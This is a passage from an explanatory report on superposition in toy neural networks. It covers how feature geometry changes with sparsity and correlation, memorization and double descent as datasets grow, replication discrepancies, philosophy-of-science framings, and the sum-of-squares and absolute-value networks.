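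Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spectral Superposition* that if the dimensionalities add up to exactly m, the limit, the features must fall into groups at right angles to one another, with the features in each group spread evenly over that group's dimensions. They also tested trained networks in 3,200 runs with 1,024 features, varying m from 16 to 512 and the sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The total was close to m throughout, but fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features were spread over several groups.

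The theorem supports the idea of blocks but does not show that the blocks are small, since a single group containing every feature also satisfies it. Guo and colleagues predict the loss of networks with 10,000 features fairly well by treating the stored directions as one evenly spread group, in which the dimensionalities also add up to m. Even spreading determines a group's shape only when the group has exactly one more feature than it has dimensions, as in a pair, triangle or tetrahedron. Otherwise, different shapes can be evenly spread, as the cube and the antiprism both are. The sum therefore explains why some features can gain dimensionality only if others lose it, but the evidence for particular polyhedra still comes from inspecting trained networks.

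### Making one corner of a pentagon rarer

Features in real networks are unlikely to be identical, so Elhage and colleagues next made one feature differ from the rest. They began with five equally important features, each active in 5 percent of inputs, which form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Then they changed how often one feature was active.

When one of the five features in a pentagon became more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Below a certain density, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero.

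A simplified calculation made for this report shows what drives the collapse. It omits the bias and assumes the data are so sparse that features are almost never active together. In a regular pentagon, a feature with value v produces a false signal of 0.31v in each of its two neighbors, for a total squared error of 0.19v². If four features have density p and the fifth has density q, the expected loss is 0.19(4p + q)/3. Storing the four as two pairs and ignoring the fifth gives a loss of q/3, so the pentagon has the lower loss only if q is above about 0.94p. Trained networks can keep the pentagon at lower values of q because they can stretch it and use negative biases to suppress the false signals.

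The rare feature's density matters here, although it did not affect the choice between pairing and ignoring a feature in the two-feature map. In a pentagon, the four ordinary features interfere with their neighbors whenever they are active, which does not happen in an antipodal pair. Making the fifth feature rarer reduces the benefit of storing it but leaves most of this interference in place.

Elhage and colleagues kept only the best of several runs at each setting. Some of the rejected runs had settled in the pentagon where two pairs had lower loss, or the reverse, so the team could track the loss of each arrangement past the point where the two curves crossed. This directly confirmed that the collapse was a first-order transition.

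Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage for frequent features in their large networks when the feature densities followed a power law. More frequent features took up more of the hidden space, as measured by leverage scores, and as the hidden layer widened, the networks stored the rarest features last.

A smaller experiment appears to contradict this. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) gave all five features different densities in a network with two hidden dimensions. None of the networks stored all five. When the features were equally important, the networks left out the *most frequent* ones. A comment under the post suggests that the bias approximated them instead, and the formula from the two-feature map, p/3 − p²/4, makes this plausible. It gives a loss of 1/12 for ignoring a feature that is always active, the same as for one active in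 a third of inputs. If some of Jain's features were active most of the time, ignoring them added little loss, while storing them would have interfered with the others on most inputs. Jain's evidence is also weaker, since it comes from eight runs per setup with no selection of the best.

### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also dropped the assumption that features occur independently. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, although active features still take different values. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

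Anticorrelated features are ideal for an antipodal pair because they are never active together. When two features are perfectly correlated, each is active whenever the other is, so the options compare as they do at p = 1 in the two-feature map without a bias. An antipodal pair is then no better than ignoring one feature, and averaging the two gives only a quarter of that loss.

The trained networks fit this reasoning. When there was enough room, correlated features were orthogonal and did not interfere. With less room, they sat side by side, so their overlap was positive. With still less, they merged into a single direction representing their average. In one sweep, the team trained networks with two hidden dimensions on three correlated pairs of features. At high sparsity, the six features formed a hexagon with correlated features next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair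 moved together and merged, until the solution matched principal component analysis.

In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, although the network as a whole was in superposition. If real networks do the same, methods that assume no superposition might work on a narrow range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues caution that this would not be enough to support safety claims, which have to hold for all inputs.

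Correlations also affect whether separate training runs give the same result. When features are identical and independent, any feature can end up at any corner of a shape. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured this by training ten networks in each condition and comparing the angles between the same pairs of features across networks. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between networks was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 when the correlations covered all the features. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

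### How well the shapes survive

Even with identical features, the shapes are not always clean. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two members of the original team, later reported in a note that the structure is often cleaner with more features in the same space and longer training. The main result is still easy to reproduce, and the replications at OpenAI and Redwood Research included similar plots.

Correlations between features can change the geometry. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a ring, so that each feature occurs most often with its neighbors. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature directions also formed a ring, in the order of the correlations, much as in a linear network. With six to ten dimensions, the network with a ReLU switched to the familiar antipodal pairs. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12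 features can form such pairs at right angles to one another.

Their network trained on Wikipedia text also placed the 12 months around a circle in calendar order. The circle resembles the earlier polygons but has a different cause. Independent features form a pentagon because spreading out limits interference, whereas January sits near February because the two words often appear together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. In wider networks, the months moved toward right angles to one another and the circle disappeared, but the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern.

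Regular polygons seem to depend on features being nearly identical and independent. Small departures from these conditions distort the polygons, as with the stretched pentagon. Antipodal pairs are more stable than the other shapes. When features are strongly correlated and the layer is narrow, clusters and circles that reflect the data replace the polygons. The geometry also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues note that a related network with a quadratic objective favors one large block, whereas the ReLU network forms small shapes.

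Elhage and colleagues wrote from the start that the geometry seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their toy network. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but were much less sure the geometry would. The later work gives little reason to look for square antiprisms in a language model, but it does support the broader idea that the way features occur together shapes how a network arranges them.

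### Experiments without a prediction

Nobody predicted the fractions. The team varied the sparsity, saw unexplained flat stretches in a curve, defined a quantity to examine them, and used it to find more regularities. Philosophers of science call this kind of work *exploratory experimentation*. In *Entering New Fields*, Friedrich Steinle (1997) wrote that no specific theory drives it, and that scientists typically practice it when they have no theory of a subject, or even no concepts suited to it. Beauchemin and Staley write that Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced the term independently, and that later discussion contrasts such work with experiments designed to test a hypothesis stated in advance.

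Elliott (2007) lists the marks of exploratory experimentation in Steinle's account: researchers vary conditions systematically, look for regularities of the form "if this, then that", form new concepts to express them, and try to find out which conditions are necessary. The geometry experiments have all of these marks. The new concept is feature dimensionality, which revealed clusters at 2/3 and 2/5 that an average would have hidden. Making one feature rarer, or making several occur together, showed which shapes depend on the features being identical and independent. Members of the same team later extended the concept to training examples, which also form polygons when the dataset is small.

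But the team already had a theory, the superposition hypothesis, and had designed the network to demonstrate it. Interpreting m/‖W‖² as dimensions per feature makes sense only to someone who already thinks of features as directions. Part of the work also tested an explanation they already had. By the time they made the pentagon collapse, they had attributed abrupt changes to loss curves crossing, and they checked that the curves crossed.

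This mixture does not rule out Steinle's description. Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that exploratory and theoretical work need not exclude each other, and they count systematically varying a model's parameters as exploration. The superposition hypothesis guided the team's choice of network but did not specify how the features would be arranged, and the team had no concept for a feature that gets two fifths of a dimension.

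A larger difference from Steinle's account is that Elhage and colleagues already had equations that determined the best arrangement at every sparsity, because they had written down the network, the data and the loss themselves. An early investigator of electricity had no equations from which to calculate the results of an experiment. Elhage and colleagues explored because they could not solve theirs for 400 features, and the regularities they found are first of all facts about the solutions.

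## Memorized examples and general features as the dataset grows

In all the sweeps so far, the networks trained on freshly generated inputs, so they had no repeated examples to memorize. Real networks train on finite datasets, and language models can reproduce some passages word for word. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) gave the toy network a fixed set of T training examples and varied T.

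Chris Olah and Tom Henighan wanted to know what a network stores when it memorizes. Reserving one neuron for each memorized passage, like a lookup table, would be very inefficient. Memorized passages are good candidates for superposition because, like anticorrelated features, they never occur together. Olah roughly predicted what would happen, whereas the earlier polygons of features had come as a surprise. Henighan then had to tune the training settings carefully to produce the predicted result.

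The inputs have n = 10,000 equally important features with sparsity S = 0.999, so about ten are active in each input. Unlike in the earlier work, the team rescaled every input to length 1. They used m = 2 hidden dimensions so that they could draw the hidden layer on a flat plot. Each network trained for 50,000 steps, and each step used the whole dataset instead of a random batch. *Weight decay* shrank all the weights slightly at every step. For each dataset size, the team trained four networks on four different random datasets. They chose this task to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

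### A polygon of examples

In networks trained on a few examples, the feature directions, which are the columns of W, look disordered when plotted. But the hidden vectors of the training examples, hᵢ = WXᵢ, where Xᵢ is the i-th example, form a regular polygon with one corner for each of the T training examples.

To follow the change as T grows, Henighan and colleagues extended feature dimensionality to examples by putting hidden vectors in place of the columns:

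D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

As in the polygons of features, each of the T corners gets 2/T of a dimension. The measured values matched this for small datasets.

A polygon with many corners looks like a poor way to keep examples apart, because neighboring examples point in almost the same direction. The bias and the ReLU make it work. Suppose that no two examples share an active feature and that all hidden vectors have length r. If a feature has the value v in one example, the simplest solution gives it a signal of r²v when that example is the input, and r²v cos(360°/T) when a neighboring example is. The bias has to lower the first signal to v and the second to zero or less. That is possible only if

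r² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(360°/T))

| Examples T | Dimensionality of each example, 2/T | Smallest r for perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.067 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 22.5 |

The required length grows almost in proportion to T. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of examples that do not overlap. Weight decay discourages such long vectors, and in the trained networks the lengths peaked at around T = 30.

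The calculation requires every input to have length 1, so the team rescaled the inputs. Separate weights for compressing and reconstructing the inputs would have made this unnecessary. The assumption that examples share no features is nearly true here. Two random inputs share 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 active features on average, so only about one pair in a hundred overlaps.

### Two plots of the same weights

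The same weights look chaotic in one plot and orderly in the other because training constrains the weighted sum of each example's columns much more tightly than it constrains any single column. With five examples, only about 50 of the 10,000 features are ever active. The network only has to output zero for the rest, and a slightly negative bias is enough for that, so their columns can stay close to their small random starting values. The columns of the 50 active features differ in length because the features had different values, and their exact directions matter little as long as the bias can keep those features' outputs at zero for the other four examples. But the ten or so columns that belong to one example, added in the right proportions, give a corner of the pentagon.

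With only five examples, the data can't show whether the real features are the 10,000 coordinates or five features that are each active in exactly one input. Under the second description, the network is in ordinary superposition, with five very sparse features in two dimensions. The experimenter designed the process that generates the data, so they know that new inputs will combine the 10,000 coordinates in new ways. Whether the pentagon counts as memorization depends on those new inputs, which the network has not seen.

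A messy plot is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple structure. The team found the order by plotting a different set of vectors computed from the same weights. People who study real networks can also try this, because they may well have a list of the training examples even though they usually have no list of the features.

Olah tried it on a small network with 512 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. He scored each training image using the same quantity as the leverage score Fred Zhang used for features. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to believe that the network had memorized them, though he called the evidence far from conclusive. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, reproduced the scores and found that their curve looked much the same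 before training, when the network could not have memorized anything, so a high score may simply mean that an image is unusual.

### More data can make the network worse

With large datasets, from about T = 5,000, five features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. Each of the five gets noticeably less than the expected 2/5 of a dimension, probably because thousands of tiny contributions from the ignored features add up in the denominator. At dataset sizes between the small and the large, neither plot shows a clean shape.

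In this middle range, the loss on new inputs rises before it falls again, so a network trained on more data can do worse than one trained on less. Researchers call this *double descent*. The name comes from experiments with networks of increasing size, in which the loss on new inputs falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

The switch is much more striking in the geometry than in the performance, where the bump is small in absolute terms. All inputs have length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1, and the peak in the paper is about 1.01. The five features of the pentagon account for only 5/10,000 of the total squared length of the inputs, so even a network that has learned them perfectly does barely better than one that outputs zeros.

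The bump may arise because new inputs combine features from different training examples. At T = 5, a new input seldom contains any feature that occurred in training, so the output is close to zero and the loss is close to 1. At T = 1,000, each feature has occurred roughly once. A new input with ten active features then adds up columns from about ten different training examples, and the network outputs fragments of whichever examples lie near the combined direction.

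Henighan and colleagues varied T and m together, training four networks for each combination, to check whether the bump was specific to two hidden dimensions. They again found regions where more data made the test loss worse, and also regions where a wider hidden layer did. Results were much more consistent for m above 3. In networks with m = 4, longer training made the bump larger, while stronger weight decay made it smaller and eliminated it at 1.0, a hundred times the usual value.

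Double descent also occurs in linear models, so it is not evidence that examples are in superposition. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it in a linear model and traces it back to three decades before it recently became well known. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that it also occurs in linear regression as the dataset grows, with the peak where the model can just barely fit its training set. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports cases of it in other autoencoders. The evidence that the toy network stores examples in superposition is the polygons and the measured dimensionalities. The toy network adds to the older work by showing what the weights store on either side of the peak.

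### A replication that did not quite match

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the sweep for m = 2 after seeing preliminary results. He found the same three ranges, with similar pictures in each, but his numbers differed from those in the paper.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Messy middle range begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| General features begin | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
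| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

The last difference is enormous, given that a blank output has a loss of 1. A loss of 5,000 means the outputs were typically about 70 times as long as the inputs. Jermyn got the same discrepancies every time he reran his networks, which, as far as he could tell, he had trained exactly as described.

In their published reply, Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed but did not know which. They were not very concerned, because for this toy problem they only really cared about "the existence of the transition", not exactly where it falls.

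This is a reasonable position if the aim is to show that something is possible. A single well-documented network is enough to establish that memorizing and generalizing can both take the form of superposition, and Jermyn's networks confirm it. The figure of 5,000 would be of little use elsewhere, since it depends on an invented sparsity. But the reply leaves unidentified a setting that apparently shifts the switch by a factor of four, and anyone who wanted to predict when a network stops memorizing would need to know what it is. A transition in one carefully tuned setup is also little evidence of how common such transitions are.

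Hobbhahn's replication is more informative about how common these patterns are, because he deliberately changed the setup. He used 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and made each one ten times as frequent. The bump and the polygons still appeared, and he also found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers. He concluded that double descent is "a fairly regular phenomenon" to be expected in many settings.

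Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent rarely shows up in practical deep learning, because ordinary precautions against overfitting suppress it, and that explaining it in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. They think such phenomena are worth studying when they help refine theories that apply more broadly. By that standard, the exact location of the switch in one toy network matters little, and a general account of what determines the location would matter more. Jermyn went on to look for such an account.

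### Two explanations for where the switch falls

Jermyn asked what sets the dataset size at which general features appear, and Henighan and colleagues suggested two possibilities. The network may switch from memorizing examples to learning general features when it can no longer fit the examples into superposition, for instance because weight decay keeps the vectors too short. Or it may switch when each feature has occurred several times in different combinations, which makes it possible to tell the features apart. If a feature has occurred only once, the data can't distinguish it from the nine or so features that occurred with it.

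The explanations make different predictions. If weight decay limits how many examples the network can store, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen at smaller datasets. If the switch instead depends on features appearing repeatedly, it should happen at a fixed value of T(1 − S), the expected number of times a feature occurs in the dataset.

When Jermyn varied the weight decay rate, the jump in feature dimensionality that marks the switch from memorized examples to general features stayed at the same dataset size, T. He then varied the feature density, 1 − S, and plotted the dimensionalities against T(1 − S) instead of T. This product is the average number of times each feature appears in the dataset. The curves for very different densities lined up, with the jump at roughly ten appearances per feature.

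The proportionality is better supported than the constant of ten. At a density of 0.001, the switch at T = 5,000 in the original paper corresponds to five appearances per feature, and Jermyn's switch at T = 20,000 corresponds to twenty. Whatever caused the mismatch between the two sets of networks evidently changes the constant. Hobbhahn's result fits the proportionality, since his features were ten times as frequent and his bump came at datasets ten times smaller.

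### Causes as handles

Jermyn's test follows the pattern on which the philosopher James Woodward bases *interventionism*, his account of causation and explanation. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a barometer. Low readings go together with storms because low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm.

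The "right way" of changing X is called an *intervention*. It must override whatever normally sets X, and it must affect Y only through X. Giving patients a pill fails the second condition if they recover because they expect to, since the pill then affects recovery through their expectations rather than through the drug. The intervention also must not be linked to other causes of Y, or change them.

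The experiments with m = 4 showed that weight decay affects the height of the bump, but Jermyn found that it does not affect where the switch falls, at least over the range he tried. A setting can affect one property of a sweep without affecting another, so whether weight decay matters can only be answered for a specific property.

Toy networks suit this kind of test because the experimenter sets every value directly, so nothing in the data influences the weight decay rate, for example. But changing the density changes more than how often features appear. If n stays at 10,000 and the density rises from 0.001 to 0.01, each feature appears ten times as often, but the number of active features per example also rises from 10 to 100, and the average number of features that two examples share rises from 0.01 to 1. The switch from memorized examples to general features might depend on this overlap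 and not on how often features appear.

With n fixed, the overlap between two examples grows with the square of the density. If overlap determined when networks switch from memorized examples to general features, a tenfold increase in density should move the switch to datasets a hundred times smaller. Curves that line up when plotted against T(1 − S) imply a factor of ten instead. Hobbhahn's networks can't distinguish between the two explanations, because he reduced n by the same factor by which he raised the density. The overlap therefore grew only tenfold, and both explanations predict the shift he saw.

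Another difficulty is that an experimenter can set the product T(1 − S) to 10 in many ways, for example with 10,000 examples at a density of 0.001 or 1,000 examples at 0.01. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, illustrates this problem with total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful and a protective kind. Two patients with the same total can face very different risks, so "the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease" has no definite value. Dong calls such a variable heterogeneous. It can still serve as a cause where the different ways of setting it have nearly the same effect.

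For two hidden dimensions, T(1 − S) passes this test, because the curves line up regardless of which T and S produce a given value. For larger m, they line up less cleanly. The same number of appearances then corresponds to different dimensionalities at different densities, so something else must also matter. Jermyn also noticed that the highest feature dimensionality declines as the dataset keeps growing after the switch, which neither explanation predicts. He called his evidence suggestive and thought there might be more going on.

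The rule about appearances holds across very different densities and weight decay rates when m = 2, and it weakens as m grows. Although it fails at larger m, it can still be useful as an explanation. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that a relationship can explain without being a law if it is invariant, meaning that it holds under some range of changes.

Network size is an obvious candidate for the missing factor. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports dataset-size sweeps in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models also go from memorizing to generalizing as the dataset grows, and larger models switch at larger dataset sizes because they can memorize more examples. Jermyn's weight decay test counted against a similar explanation, but it varied only one limit on how many examples a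 network can store. Other limits, such as the number of dimensions, could still affect the switch.

### From dependence to mechanism

Even where the pattern holds, it only connects a setting to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomized trial, which can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. Jermyn's curves show that the switch depends on how often features appear, but not that it happens because repeated appearance makes the features distinguishable during training.

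In another experiment, which comes closer to the mechanism, he repeated a single example several times within a dataset large enough for the network to learn general features. This changes how often that example appears but not the density. Two or three copies made little difference. In a network trained on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, the repeated example took the place of one of the five features in the pentagon. When he repeated more than five examples, five of them took all five places and the network stored no general features. So examples and features compete for the same space, and one network can hold both.

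Jermyn estimated how many copies of an example the dataset must contain for a network to memorize it rather than store general features. A feature appears T(1 − S) times, and storing it reduces the error each time. An example contains about n(1 − S) active features, so memorizing one with R copies reduces the error on about Rn(1 − S) feature values. The two benefits are equal when R = T/n, regardless of S. In trained networks with two different combinations of n and S, the boundary between memorizing examples and storing features was near R = 0.4T/n when T/n was large. When T/n was small, memorization required more copies than estimated. The results were noisy, possibly because networks with two hidden dimensions are hard to train.

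*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a related network, an autoencoder with one layer of ReLU neurons that learns to remove noise from its inputs. It proves that if the training examples are few and well separated, the loss has a local minimum in which the weights of each neuron in use are a scaled copy of one example. If examples are plentiful, the weights instead capture statistics of groups of similar examples. The faces were visible in the weights when the network was trained on five photographs of faces, but not when it was trained on 10,000. The proof for memorization requires at least as many neurons as examples, so it covers the lookup table with one neuron per example, which Henighan and colleagues considered too inefficient, but does not explain the polygons.

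## Changing the network itself to see which results survive

Nearly all of these sweeps used the same network design, in which the network reconstructs its input, uses the same weights twice and applies a ReLU to the result. Any of these choices could be responsible for what the sweeps found. Testing that requires changing the design, because varying the sparsity or the size of the dataset leaves all three choices in place.

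After replicating the original experiments, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a different network to calculate a sum of squares (*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, 2022). It still stored important features in full, left out unimportant ones and made others share dimensions, but the antipodal pairs and small polygons did not appear.

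### A network that adds up squares

The network has to output a single number, a weighted sum of the squares of its input features:

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

This would be easy with one neuron per feature, but the network has only m neurons for n features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of all the features, and the network adds up the results and a bias. So a few neurons have to do a calculation that would naturally take more of them, whereas the network of Elhage and colleagues only has to store values and recover them.

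Squaring a weighted sum produces the squares xᵢ², with coefficients ‖Wᵢ‖², but also products xᵢxⱼ, with coefficients 2Wᵢ·Wⱼ. The target contains no products, so any overlap between two features' directions causes an error. If the features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from representing features badly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. The letter k stands for *kurtosis*, which for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of x⁴. It is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are uniform on an interval centered at 0, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). Kurtosis therefore rises as features get sparser,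 from 1.8 at p = 1 to 3 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 0.2.

Kurtosis affects only the first sum. An error in the coefficient of xᵢ² adds to the loss in proportion to the variance of xᵢ², which is k − 1. The product of two independent features has a variance of 1, whatever their kurtosis. As features become sparser, their kurtosis rises, so neglecting a feature adds more to the loss, while the same amount of interference adds no more than before.

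When the kurtosis is 3, both sums have a factor of 2, so the loss is twice the total squared difference between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the importances vᵢ. By a standard result in linear algebra, the best rank-m approximation of this matrix keeps only the m largest entries. The linear network of Elhage and colleagues did the same at every sparsity.

The formula makes it easy to compare two ways of storing six equally important features (vᵢ = 1) in three dimensions. The network can store three features and drop the other three, or give each feature half a dimension, with the lengths chosen to minimize the loss.

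| Density p | Kurtosis k | Loss if three features are dropped | Loss if all six share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | **2.4** | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 24 | **9.6** |

As before, losses are comparable only within a row, because each density sets a different task.

### A budget of dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues explain the outcome by treating the m dimensions as a limited resource that the features share. They call the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets its *capacity*, and Shi and colleagues show that the formula for capacity is algebraically the same as the one for feature dimensionality. Each feature's capacity Cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most m.

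If a little extra capacity would lower the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving capacity from B to A improves the network. No such move can help at the optimum, so the marginal gain from capacity must be the same for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. It can be higher for a feature that already has a whole dimension, because that feature can't receive any more, and lower for a feature with none, because there is no capacity to take away. This is why so many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

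The argument requires only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each division of the budget can be achieved with some set of weights. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second condition. They also tried another definition of capacity, equivalent to the leverage score in Fred Zhang's comment, and their results for this network were essentially unchanged.

Whether features share depends on how the marginal gain changes as a feature gets more capacity. In the sum-of-squares network, the interference that involves feature i depends only on its length and its capacity. With the best length for each capacity, the marginal gain is

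2 · [(k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)]²

When k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, and the best solution spreads capacity across features. When k is below 3, the denominator shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so a feature with slightly more capacity than the others benefits more from a further increase. The best solution then gives some features full capacity and the others none.

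### Six features in three dimensions

For their map, Scherlis and colleagues gave five features an importance of 1 and varied the importance V of the sixth. The marginal gains show where its treatment changes. While the network ignores the odd feature, the other five share three dimensions and get 0.6 each. The odd feature should stay at zero as long as its first bit of capacity is worth no more than theirs, which means

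V ≤ 2 / (2 + 0.6(k − 3))

If it has a dimension to itself, the other five share two dimensions and get 0.4 each. It should keep the whole dimension if its last bit of capacity is worth at least as much as theirs:

V ≥ (k − 1) / (2 + 0.4(k − 3))

| Density p | Kurtosis k | Ignored below V = | Own dimension above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
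| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

At a density of 0.6 or more, the odd feature goes from ignored to fully stored as V passes 1, and it never shares a dimension. At a density of 0.2, its capacity between the two thresholds is 5V/(5 + V) − ⅓, which gives 0.12 at V = 0.5, 0.5 at V = 1 and 0.82 at V = 1.5. The odd feature gets its own dimension at any sparsity once V exceeds 2.5.

These numbers can't be placed directly on the two-feature map of Elhage and colleagues, where importance multiplies the loss. Here vᵢ multiplies the feature's contribution to the target, and ignoring the feature adds (k − 1)vᵢ² to the loss. Ignoring a feature with V = 1.82 therefore adds about 3.3 times as much loss as ignoring an ordinary one.

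Sharing also begins differently in the two networks, whatever units are used. In the two-feature map, the extra feature's weight jumped from 0 to −1. In the sum-of-squares network, capacity jumps only if the features are fairly dense. For sparser features, it rises continuously from zero, although its slope changes suddenly at both thresholds. The two kinds of change meet at a kurtosis of 3 and equal importance, where every division that uses the whole capacity budget is equally good. Scherlis and colleagues liken this to the critical point of a physical system, where a line of abrupt transitions ends, but they doubt that the analogy goes much further.

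Elhage and colleagues saw the abrupt transition as a reason to hope that superposition could be eliminated rather than merely reduced. They argued that if superposition is a phase with a sharp boundary, there should be conditions under which it is completely absent. The sum-of-squares network supports this hope because it has no superposition below a kurtosis of 3, even though sparser features enter superposition gradually rather than abruptly.

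### Two networks and three activation functions

The new network differs from the old one in its task and its activation function. To separate the effects of these two differences, Scherlis and colleagues trained both networks with three activation functions, namely squaring, ReLU and GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. In their own network, they also changed the function in the target. They ran the sweeps with six features in three dimensions and with six features in five dimensions.

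The network that used squaring instead of a ReLU gave maps of the same general shape every time, with a jump where the features were only mildly sparse and a smooth passage through a shared region where they were sparser. The original comparison found superposition in a ReLU network but not in a linear one. The ReLU is therefore not essential, since squaring also allows superposition.

The reconstruction network also ignores, shares or fully stores features, but the region where it shares them is wider. Over much of that region, a feature's capacity stays close to ½, the value for an antipodal pair, instead of changing steadily with importance. With six features in three dimensions, though not in five, the network left a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

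The bias-free losses from the two-feature map may explain this. Six features fit into three dimensions as three pairs. If the important feature, with importance I, had a dimension to itself, the other five would have to fit into two dimensions, which hold only two pairs, so the network would have to ignore one feature, adding p/3 to the loss. Pairing the important feature with an ordinary one instead adds p²(1 + I)/6, which is less as long as I is below 2/p − 1. That limit is 19 at p = 0.1 and 199 at p = 0.01. In five dimensions, all six features fit with only one pair, which two ordinary features can form. An important enough feature gets its own dimension in both networks, but the importance required can be 2.5 times that of an ordinary feature in the five-dimensional network and hundreds of times in the three-dimensional one.

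Opposite pairs work well in the reconstruction network because its ReLU removes negative interference. The sum-of-squares loss squares every overlap, so opposite directions are no better than any others that overlap equally. In the sum-of-squares network, the features in superposition form one large block in which each overlaps with many others. Scherlis and colleagues also proved the theorem about groups at right angles that Ivanov and colleagues later tested at scale. Within a group, a feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. The best solution for the sum-of-squares network has that property anyway, so using a single group does not increase its loss. Scherlis and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction network does better with lengths that are not proportional to capacity, which separate groups allow.

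Block size affects how easily a network can be interpreted. In a small block, one can choose axes that each mix only a few features, whereas in a large block any choice of axes mixes many. The later networks give little support to the idea that superposition generally comes in tidy pairs and polygons.

### Calculating absolute values

Elhage and colleagues had already trained a network to compute the absolute value of each input feature, with features ranging from −1 to 1. Unlike their main network, it has a ReLU in the hidden layer as well as at the output, and separate weights into and out of the hidden layer. The hidden ReLU makes individual neurons meaningful, because rotating the hidden layer would now change what the network computes.

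Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement. In the main experiment, Elhage and colleagues used n = 100 features with importances of 0.8ⁱ and m = 40 neurons, which can handle only 20 features this way. With dense data, each neuron responded to one feature. When the data was sparse enough, neurons responded to more than one feature, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Elhage and colleagues warn that the losses don't measure how much extra computation superposition makes possible, because each sparsity level sets a different task.

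At intermediate sparsities, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more others. Their strongest activations therefore nearly always indicated the main feature, while weaker ones were ambiguous. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, and Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance suggestive. Neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature.

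They also worked out how some of the mixed neurons function. One type receives two features with weights 2 and −½ and sends its output to them with weights ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, and it adds the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's value is ½, and it adds the correct 1 to the second output but only a false ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on the second output. Another neuron pushes that output far below zero whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the negative value into zero. The network again makes interference negative so that a ReLU removes it, but here it needs an extra neuron.

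### Mixed neurons with room to spare

The main experiments of Scherlis and colleagues and of Elhage and colleagues used networks with fewer neurons than features. In other experiments, the network had enough neurons for every feature, but some neurons still responded to more than one.

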